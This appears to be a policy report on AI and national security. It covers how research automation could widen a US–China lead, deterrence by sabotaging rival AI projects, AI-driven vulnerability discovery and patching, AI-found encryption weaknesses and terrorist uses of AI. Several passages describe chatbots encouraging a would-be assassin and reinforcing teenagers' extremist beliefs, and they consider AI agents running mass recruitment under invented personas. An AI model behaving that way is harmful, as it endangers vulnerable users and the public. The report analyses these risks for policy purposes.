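A better argument is that AI makes failed attempts cheap. If six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, that idea costs about $1.4 million. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the AI is the better investment even if each of its ideas is a million times less likely to work. This holds only when ideas are cheap to check, which is true of codebreaking and some kinds of design, but not of a sensor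 that someone has to try out at sea.

Submarines are the part of a nuclear arsenal that is hardest for an enemy to destroy in a first strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science of finding it would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of its service.

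Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so neither independently supports the other. OpenAI also sells AI to the Pentagon. The tenfold figure is an illustration. It happens to match Microsoft's stated goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but nobody has measured such a speedup across a whole field. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI could slow science by making flawed theories predict well enough that scientists keep using them.

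The time it takes to build and deploy equipment also limits the attacker. A navy that discovers how to detect submarines still has to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean, which gives the other side time to respond. The danger is greatest when a discovery requires little new hardware. The practitioners in the survey seemed to expect more from AI in existing digital work than in new science. When asked which national security functions would benefit most, 78 per cent chose cyber security and defence and 73 per cent chose intelligence analysis, but only 34 per cent chose scientific and military innovation.

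### How fast a lead could grow

Suppose that a rival is four months behind the leading country in AI. The leader then automates its research and moves ten times as fast for four months, while the rival continues at the old pace. The leader makes 40 months of progress and the rival makes four. The gap grows from four months to 40, measured in progress at the old pace. In general,

gap = starting gap + (leader's pace − rival's pace) × time

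where a pace of 1 is the old rate of progress. With a starting gap of four months, the formula gives:

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 months | 112 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24 months | 64 months |
| 2 | 1 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1.4 | 1 | 5.6 months | 8.8 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 months | 4 months |

The tenfold case is hypothetical. METR's main estimate for Anthropic corresponds to a pace of about 2, and its estimate for all developers corresponds to 1.4. If Chinese companies use AI in their own research about as effectively, the last row applies and the gap doesn't grow.

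Even the 40-month gap in progress may amount to only a few months of calendar time. Suppose the rival can also automate its research once it reaches the stage at which the leader did. It gets there after four months and then moves ten times as fast too. It is still 40 months of progress behind, but it now covers that distance in four months. If the leader then hits a limit and drops back to the old pace, the rival catches up in about four and a half months. The lead becomes long in calendar time only if the rival can't automate at all, for example because it lacks chips.

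A short lead could still matter if the military benefit arrives suddenly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning. Many military operations contain traps, where a move looks good at first and turns out badly several steps later. If seeing a trap requires looking seven moves ahead, a side that can plan only six will fall into it, while a side that can plan eight can avoid it and set similar traps for others. A modest improvement in planning therefore makes a large difference only when it crosses that depth. Real operations also depend on luck and bad information, so the advantage would be less clear than in the example.

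### What shrinks a lead

The actual gap between the United States and China is probably larger than four months. The Institute for Progress report that examined the July letter on pacing, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. It attributes the lead largely to chips, since the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China.

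That advantage could be bigger. The United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese companies buy American chips legally, smuggle them in, order them through front companies abroad and rent them in foreign data centres. According to the White House, the company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

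The lead shrinks most simply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model. Published research also helps rivals, who can read about a better training method instead of having to discover it. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. If the estimate is right, that would nearly double the lead, but it comes from an industry that wants protection from its competitors.

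Secrecy may also protect discoveries less well than it used to. The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could work out this kind of technical secret from scratch, without espionage.

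A rival would catch up fastest by stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Fist and colleagues judge that well-resourced state hackers can already steal them and that AI companies cannot prevent it. They expect a model that could fully automate AI research to be a prime target, because the thief could also use it to build later models.

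A rival that steals a model's weights still has only its own chips. Suppose a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power steals a model that can do AI research by itself. The theft closes the gap that day. But the rival can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so in Cotra's Cobb-Douglas formula its algorithms improve a tenth as fast. If the leader is moving at ten times the old pace, the rival moves at about the old pace. The leader then gains nine months of old-pace progress on the rival every month, and the rival would have to keep stealing models to keep up. This calculation is rough, and the rival would do better if it concentrated its chips in one project while the leader's were spread across several companies and millions of customers.

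Some protection looks affordable for leading AI companies. Fist and colleagues cite estimates from the research organisation RAND that a data centre secure enough to protect a model from the most capable states would cost $277–345 million, and a small prototype $37–50 million. These companies spend far more than that on computing. However, the estimates are for a site that runs finished models, and companies also need to protect the much larger data centres where they train them.

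Slow adoption can cancel a lead even without theft. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead but its forces take 18 months to start using a new model, as the government's secure cloud did with GPT-4. If China's forces can use an equally good Chinese model within ten months of its release, they get that capability no later than American forces. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target instead, its forces keep almost the whole lead. Generous and colleagues believe China already has close ties between its AI companies and its army, but they give no figures for how quickly Chinese forces adopt new models.

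A country's total computing power may also be a poor guide to what it could use in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce continuously and how long it would take to redirect that capacity to national purposes. The United States could be far ahead on the first measure but behind on the second, because private companies own its data centres and have customers to serve.

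### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A country that expects to fall too far behind to catch up might try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains the major powers. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

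They argue that a country behind in AI has a reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that controls superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger, since AI systems that act outside their instructions are a security risk. Because everyone can see this in advance, nobody should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

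Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions. It starts with spying on AI companies and moves up to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think the defender would struggle at every level. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers would still be a danger there.

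They also suggest that countries keep the arrangement stable by making clear what would provoke each response, putting large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake. One proposal is to have AI systems carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

The threat of sabotage is much less convincing if AI improves gradually. Pruet and colleagues argue that when each advance brings only a modest benefit, the weaker country loses more by starting a conflict than by waiting, but that attacking first becomes more attractive when a small lead could bring sudden dominance. The stronger country has reason to keep developing AI in both cases, because AI is valuable even without a military use. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works best when both sides believe an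 intelligence explosion is close, and researchers still disagree about whether one will happen.

The weaker country would also have to notice in time, and in the tenfold example the whole jump takes four months. Noticing could be harder than with a nuclear programme, which needs enrichment plants and test explosions, because a software feedback loop can run in existing data centres. Pruet and colleagues list as an important unknown whether major discoveries could be made inside a data centre with little visible from outside.

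The nuclear comparison is also weak because a nuclear strike destroys a country, whereas sabotaging a training run delays a project and raises its costs. The developer can restore its data from copies and start again, perhaps in a place that is harder to reach. A rival might have to attack repeatedly to keep a determined leader from building superintelligence, and each attack would risk war.

Secret sabotage also has limited value as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a developer may mistake an attack for an ordinary failure. That makes sabotage safer to carry out, but a country that doesn't know it was attacked has no reason to change course. An open attack makes the threat clear but is more likely to bring retaliation. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side announce in advance that it is ready to sabotage, though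 an announcement would also encourage the other side to improve its defences.

A rival with enough access to corrupt a model may prefer to copy it. Theft brings the rival level with the leader and is less risky than attacking a power station. The protections that Fist and colleagues recommend against theft would also make sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep model weights away from terrorists, which requires much the same security, but they also want the major powers to remain able to disable each other's projects. Governments would find it hard to secure the weights while leaving their projects open to sabotage.

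The threat of sabotage might still work, because even a moderate chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars could make a leader hold back. But the argument that mutual sabotage would be stable rests on an analogy and has never been tested. Among the practitioners surveyed, 54 per cent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent thought it would reduce it. Their most common concern about military AI, which 62 per cent ranked among their top three risks, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control.

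### Slowing down without falling behind

A country with a large lead could use part of it to slow down and make its systems safer. This is one reason Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead, which they think policy could increase to more than two years in the best case. Under their proposal, governments would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and companies that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. Even then, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

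The length of the lead limits how long one country can wait by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only American companies waited, each delay would shorten their lead by two to three months, and three or four delays would use up an eight-month lead. Even a 40-month lead would be gone within five months if the rival country then automated its own research and moved ten times as fast.

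Slowing down together would give both countries more time, but each would need to know that the other was complying. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that when Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, it said several leading companies in several countries would need to take part. Fist and colleagues note that equipment for checking how a data centre uses its chips mostly does not exist yet, and that it would be useless against an undeclared data centre. They want intelligence agencies to track large stocks of chips much as they track nuclear material. Among practitioners, 61 per cent favoured arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10 per cent opposed them.

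Fist and colleagues also recommended using talks with China to agree on how to handle rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to check compliance. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

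Such an agreement could reduce the danger of accidental war. It would not limit how quickly either country develops AI. An incident channel also would not give either government information about how fast the other's research is moving, which it would need before agreeing to slow its own.

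## Cyber attack, cyber defence and encryption

Faster AI progress will probably affect cyber security before any other field of security, because attack and defence both consist largely of reading and writing code that a computer can quickly check. But defenders also need people to check, approve and install fixes, and those steps have sped up much less than searching for flaws.

### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

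Many cyberattacks begin with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should not allow. The attacker has to find the vulnerability, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) and use the exploit on a computer that still runs the faulty program. A defender who finds the same vulnerability has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and tell the program's maintainers, who write and test a patch. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch.

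AI can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. Once a flaw is found, AI probably helps the attacker more, because an exploit only has to work once and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, while a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. AI can write and test the patch, but a hospital, for example, still has to decide when it can switch a system off to install it.

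Releasing a patch also starts a race, since it tells attackers that older versions have a flaw. The time for which an organisation is exposed is roughly

exposure = time to install the patch − time to write an exploit

As a hypothetical example, a company that takes 30 days to install a patch is safe if attackers take 40 days to write an exploit. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 28 days, even though it patches as quickly as before.

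### How large a jump Mythos Preview was

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

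Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

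Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of model usage for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better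 at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Curl is only one program, and an unusually clean one. But other users also said the main improvement was in the quality of the reports, with fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. This matters because people have to check each report. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that the model needs less detailed instructions than its predecessors, so its users need less skill. Even so, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users told Axios people still had to direct these models and check their work.

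### Patching as the new bottleneck

Before any general release, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix the software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on this programme, reports that in about six weeks the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated "high" or "critical". Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

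Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Its figures for serious vulnerabilities show where the work slowed down:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People had checked only 28 per cent of the serious findings. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, which included some they had asked to receive unchecked. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

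In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic gave two reasons why the count of fixes might improve. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some also patch flaws without announcing it. But the company agreed that the low number reflected a real problem. It withheld details because attackers could use them, but without those details outsiders cannot check its figures.

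Organisations patch faster when they repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. This suggests that AI can do much of the repair work. Open-source patching is slower largely because flaws have to be reported to overworked outside maintainers, who must decide whether to accept a change.

Defenders had a short head start. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such models safely. On 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview reached its first partners, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. Those nine weeks were shorter than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If those safeguards work,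 defenders keep some of their advantage.

### The rise in attacks

In June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that attackers would catch up within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products. Days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber security. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

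On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

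These warnings are better evidence that attacks have increased than of how much AI contributed, because victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used. They also suggest that AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks quicker and easier to carry out. That is still serious for any organisation whose safety depended on attackers not having the time to target it.

The attackers were probably not yet using the strongest models. If open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones, as Fist and colleagues estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits around the end of 2026. If Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of the usual trend, matching it could take until mid-2027. The eight-month estimate is based on general ability, so the gap in cyber skills may be different. Once an open model catches up, anyone with the chips could run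 it without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their models.

### Whether defenders gain when both sides get stronger

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software vulnerabilities to show that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If AI has the same effect as more investment by both sides, it could make software more dangerous for a while and then safer.

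A small model of this kind shows why. Imagine a program with ten vulnerabilities. The attacker finds each one with probability x, and the defender, working independently, finds each one with the same probability. The defender manages to fix a share f of what it finds before the attacker strikes. The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

1 − (1 − x(1 − fx))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (x) | Defender fixes everything it finds (f = 1) | Defender fixes nine in ten (f = 0.9) |
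|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |
| 100% | 0% | 65% |

In the middle column, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. When both find more than that, the defender removes flaws faster than the attacker can exploit them, and if both find every flaw, the attacker has no way in. In the last column, if both sides find every flaw, the attacker still has a way in about two-thirds of the time. To get the risk below 10 per cent, the defender would have to fix about 99 per cent of the flaws in time.

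Two of the model's assumptions are probably misleading. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI systems will tend to find the same flaws. This helps whoever searches first, which is the best argument for giving defenders early access. But programs do not keep a fixed set of ten flaws. AI is helping companies write far more code than before, and new code brings new vulnerabilities.

The share of flaws that gets fixed in time also varies widely between organisations. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone look at what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Some neglect security out of inertia, while others have judged, perhaps correctly, that they aren't worth attacking.

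AI could change that judgement. If an attack costs $2,000 in skilled labour and has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $20,000, the criminal loses $1,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same attack makes $800 on average, and many small organisations become worthwhile targets at the same time. Murphy and Stone add that AI will also let attackers write exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known. An organisation that catches up with today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow.

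Their paper presents an argument without measurements, and it came out before Mythos Preview. The NCSC's observations since then fit the argument well, because attacks that good security practice would have stopped succeed mainly against organisations that don't follow it. AI's success in finding flaws may even make things harder for organisations that are slow to patch. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and its customers had to install all of them. Automatic updates can reduce some of this work, and companies that run their software in the cloud can patch it for every customer at the same time. These methods help less with factory controllers or hospital scanners that someone has to update by hand.

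### Proving that software cannot crash

Defenders could escape part of this race by showing in advance that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof that the program behaves properly on every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone has tried. A simple, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Until recently, formal verification took too much work for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

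In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned existing tests into proofs. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that no input up to a certain size could crash the test program, though it sometimes had to fix a bug first. Some of these bugs had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million per library.

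EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a test program calls one of the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could replace the proof. Claude worked on the compiled program that the computer runs, so a mistake in translating the source code could not invalidate the result.

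The guarantee has important gaps. It assumes a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V chips, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are much harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for one complete x86 program, so this gap may not last. The proofs also cover only the ways the test programs use the libraries, and other programs may use them differently. If a maintainer changes the code, the new version needs a new proof.

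A program can do the wrong thing without crashing. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. A library can accept a forged certificate without crashing or misusing memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such mistakes, called logic bugs, rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. They break rules, often unwritten, about how the software should behave.

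To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone first has to state exactly what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing this specification and choosing realistic assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the point is sound, because a program can be proved to meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification is wrong. Verification can eliminate whole classes of flaws from well-maintained software, probably starting with crashes and memory errors, but it doesn't protect organisations that are still running older, unverified versions.

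### What AI has found in encryption

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers someone has multiplied together, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so the American standards agency, NIST, has issued post-quantum standards based on problems that should be hard even for such a machine. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

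A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is worse than an ordinary software flaw because it affects every program that uses the method. Replacing the method also does not protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two results that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most common method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), pointed out that the HAWK result is easier for others to check. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can try it. The AES result reduces the theoretical work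 needed for an attack that nobody can run. Even with a formal proof, experts have to check that it proves the right statement.

Anthropic published its lattice results on 30 November, two weeks after sharing them with outside cryptographers. The most important result is a quantum computer attack on the kind of lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of those cryptographers, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice.

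The cost of the attack depends on n, the size of each building block of the lattice. Cryptographers had expected the cost to grow roughly as 2^(an), where a is a constant, so that doubling n doubles the exponent. With the new attack, the cost grows roughly as

2^(b × (log₂ n)²)

where b is another constant. Doubling n from 256 to 512 now raises the exponent by only about a quarter, so larger blocks add much less security than cryptographers had thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks. At that size the attack is hopelessly slow. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation than this and are still far out of reach.

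The panel expects the attack to improve, though it doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the strongest settings they can and make their encryption methods easy to replace. It also wants standards based on other kinds of mathematics. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

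Separately, on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some encryption systems already in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to press reports collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

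On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies did not name the affected methods and are keeping secret how they found the flaws.

Outsiders can therefore only guess how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. But the NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move, so the agency probably does not think that larger versions of RSA are already broken. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December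 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break the 2,048-bit version either.

Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who could explain the problem are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". The secrecy is defensible while the old methods are still in use. But two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third developer, perhaps in a rival state, could well do the same. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from discovering similar weaknesses.

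### A migration that takes years

The first warning about encryption that now protects the internet came only four months after Anthropic's July results, which affected no system in use. The plans for replacing that encryption predate the warning and were designed for a much slower threat, mainly from quantum computers.

| Who has to move | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | from 1 January 2027 |
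| Anthropic and OpenAI | first half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Most important US government systems, for agreeing on keys | 2030 |
| Most important US government systems, for digital signatures | 2031 |
| All US government agencies | 2035 |

The January date comes from existing encryption rules for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Matishak and Martin report that the deadlines of 2030, 2031 and 2035 come from an order President Trump signed in June, but Otto reports that the order brought the whole federal deadline forward to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish several years earlier than they had planned. Their decision to hurry is informative because they know what the weaknesses are, although young technology companies can also replace their systems more easily than a government can.

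Switching to new encryption on schedule can still be too late for some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. If an agency switches in 2035, a report it sends in 2034 that must stay secret for twenty years will depend on the old encryption until 2054.

Defenders already have replacements for the old encryption methods. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already changing its encryption and can still revise its choices. If the same discoveries had come ten years earlier, there would have been no finished standard to move to. The remaining work is mostly slow. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods, including equipment that nobody can update, and the NSA expects that some of it will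 need costly new hardware.

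## What AI adds to terrorism

Terrorist groups have so far used AI mainly for propaganda, although they might seem to have the most to gain from AI that replaces skilled labour. They have much less money and far fewer skilled people than the states and criminals behind most cyberattacks. Some extremists have also turned to chatbots for advice or encouragement, but it is hard to find a case where AI made possible an attack that would otherwise have failed. Biological weapons could change this, because one successful attack might kill a very large number of people and defenders need much more time than attackers.

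### Propaganda

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, in about 2023. Broekaert and Clarke tracked this in the group's online channels in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. Supporters started with images, and after the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one circulated a video news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Some supporters questioned whether their religion allowed such tools, and later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a ban on images of living beings.

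AI translation may help terrorist groups more than AI-generated video. Kenneth Yeo, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, gives the example of Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian who translated Arabic jihadist texts in prison in the early 2010s. His translations led many Indonesians to pledge allegiance to the Islamic State. AI can now translate such texts in minutes. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026) cites signs that an Islamic State outlet used AI to transcribe and translate its August 2023 announcement that the group's leader had died.

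Other extremists use the same tools. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes an AI-generated image of men in Muslim dress with knives outside Parliament. An account on X posted it within three hours of the murders of children in Southport in July 2024, and it drew about 900,000 views. An ordinary photograph with the same message might have reached as many people.

Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought the Islamic State a larger audience, more recruits or more violence. One likely reason is that everyone else can also produce unlimited content with AI, while people have no more time to look at it than before. Followers who care about religious authority may also distrust a sermon written by a machine. However, Broekaert and Clarke point out that even a handful of extra supporters could have deadly consequences.

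### Recruitment

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and its replies had encouraged him. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots.

Yeo does not think chatbots were the main source of extremism in these cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they strengthened beliefs the users already held. Yeo found no evidence of organised efforts to radicalise people with chatbots.

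His main worry is about AI agents, which can plan, use online tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Before chatbots, a recruiter had to build trust with each person. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian in Syria, did this over Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016, and reportedly helped radicalise people involved in an attack on a bar near Kuala Lumpur. An agent could look for vulnerable people, contact them through an invented persona and hold thousands of conversations at once.

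AI agents could be much less persuasive than human recruiters and still recruit more people. As a made-up example, a recruiter who can keep up 50 conversations a year and wins over one person in 100 would gain one recruit every two years. Agents that hold 5,000 conversations a year with a tenth of the success rate would gain five recruits a year. They would also expose the group to thousands of people who might report it.

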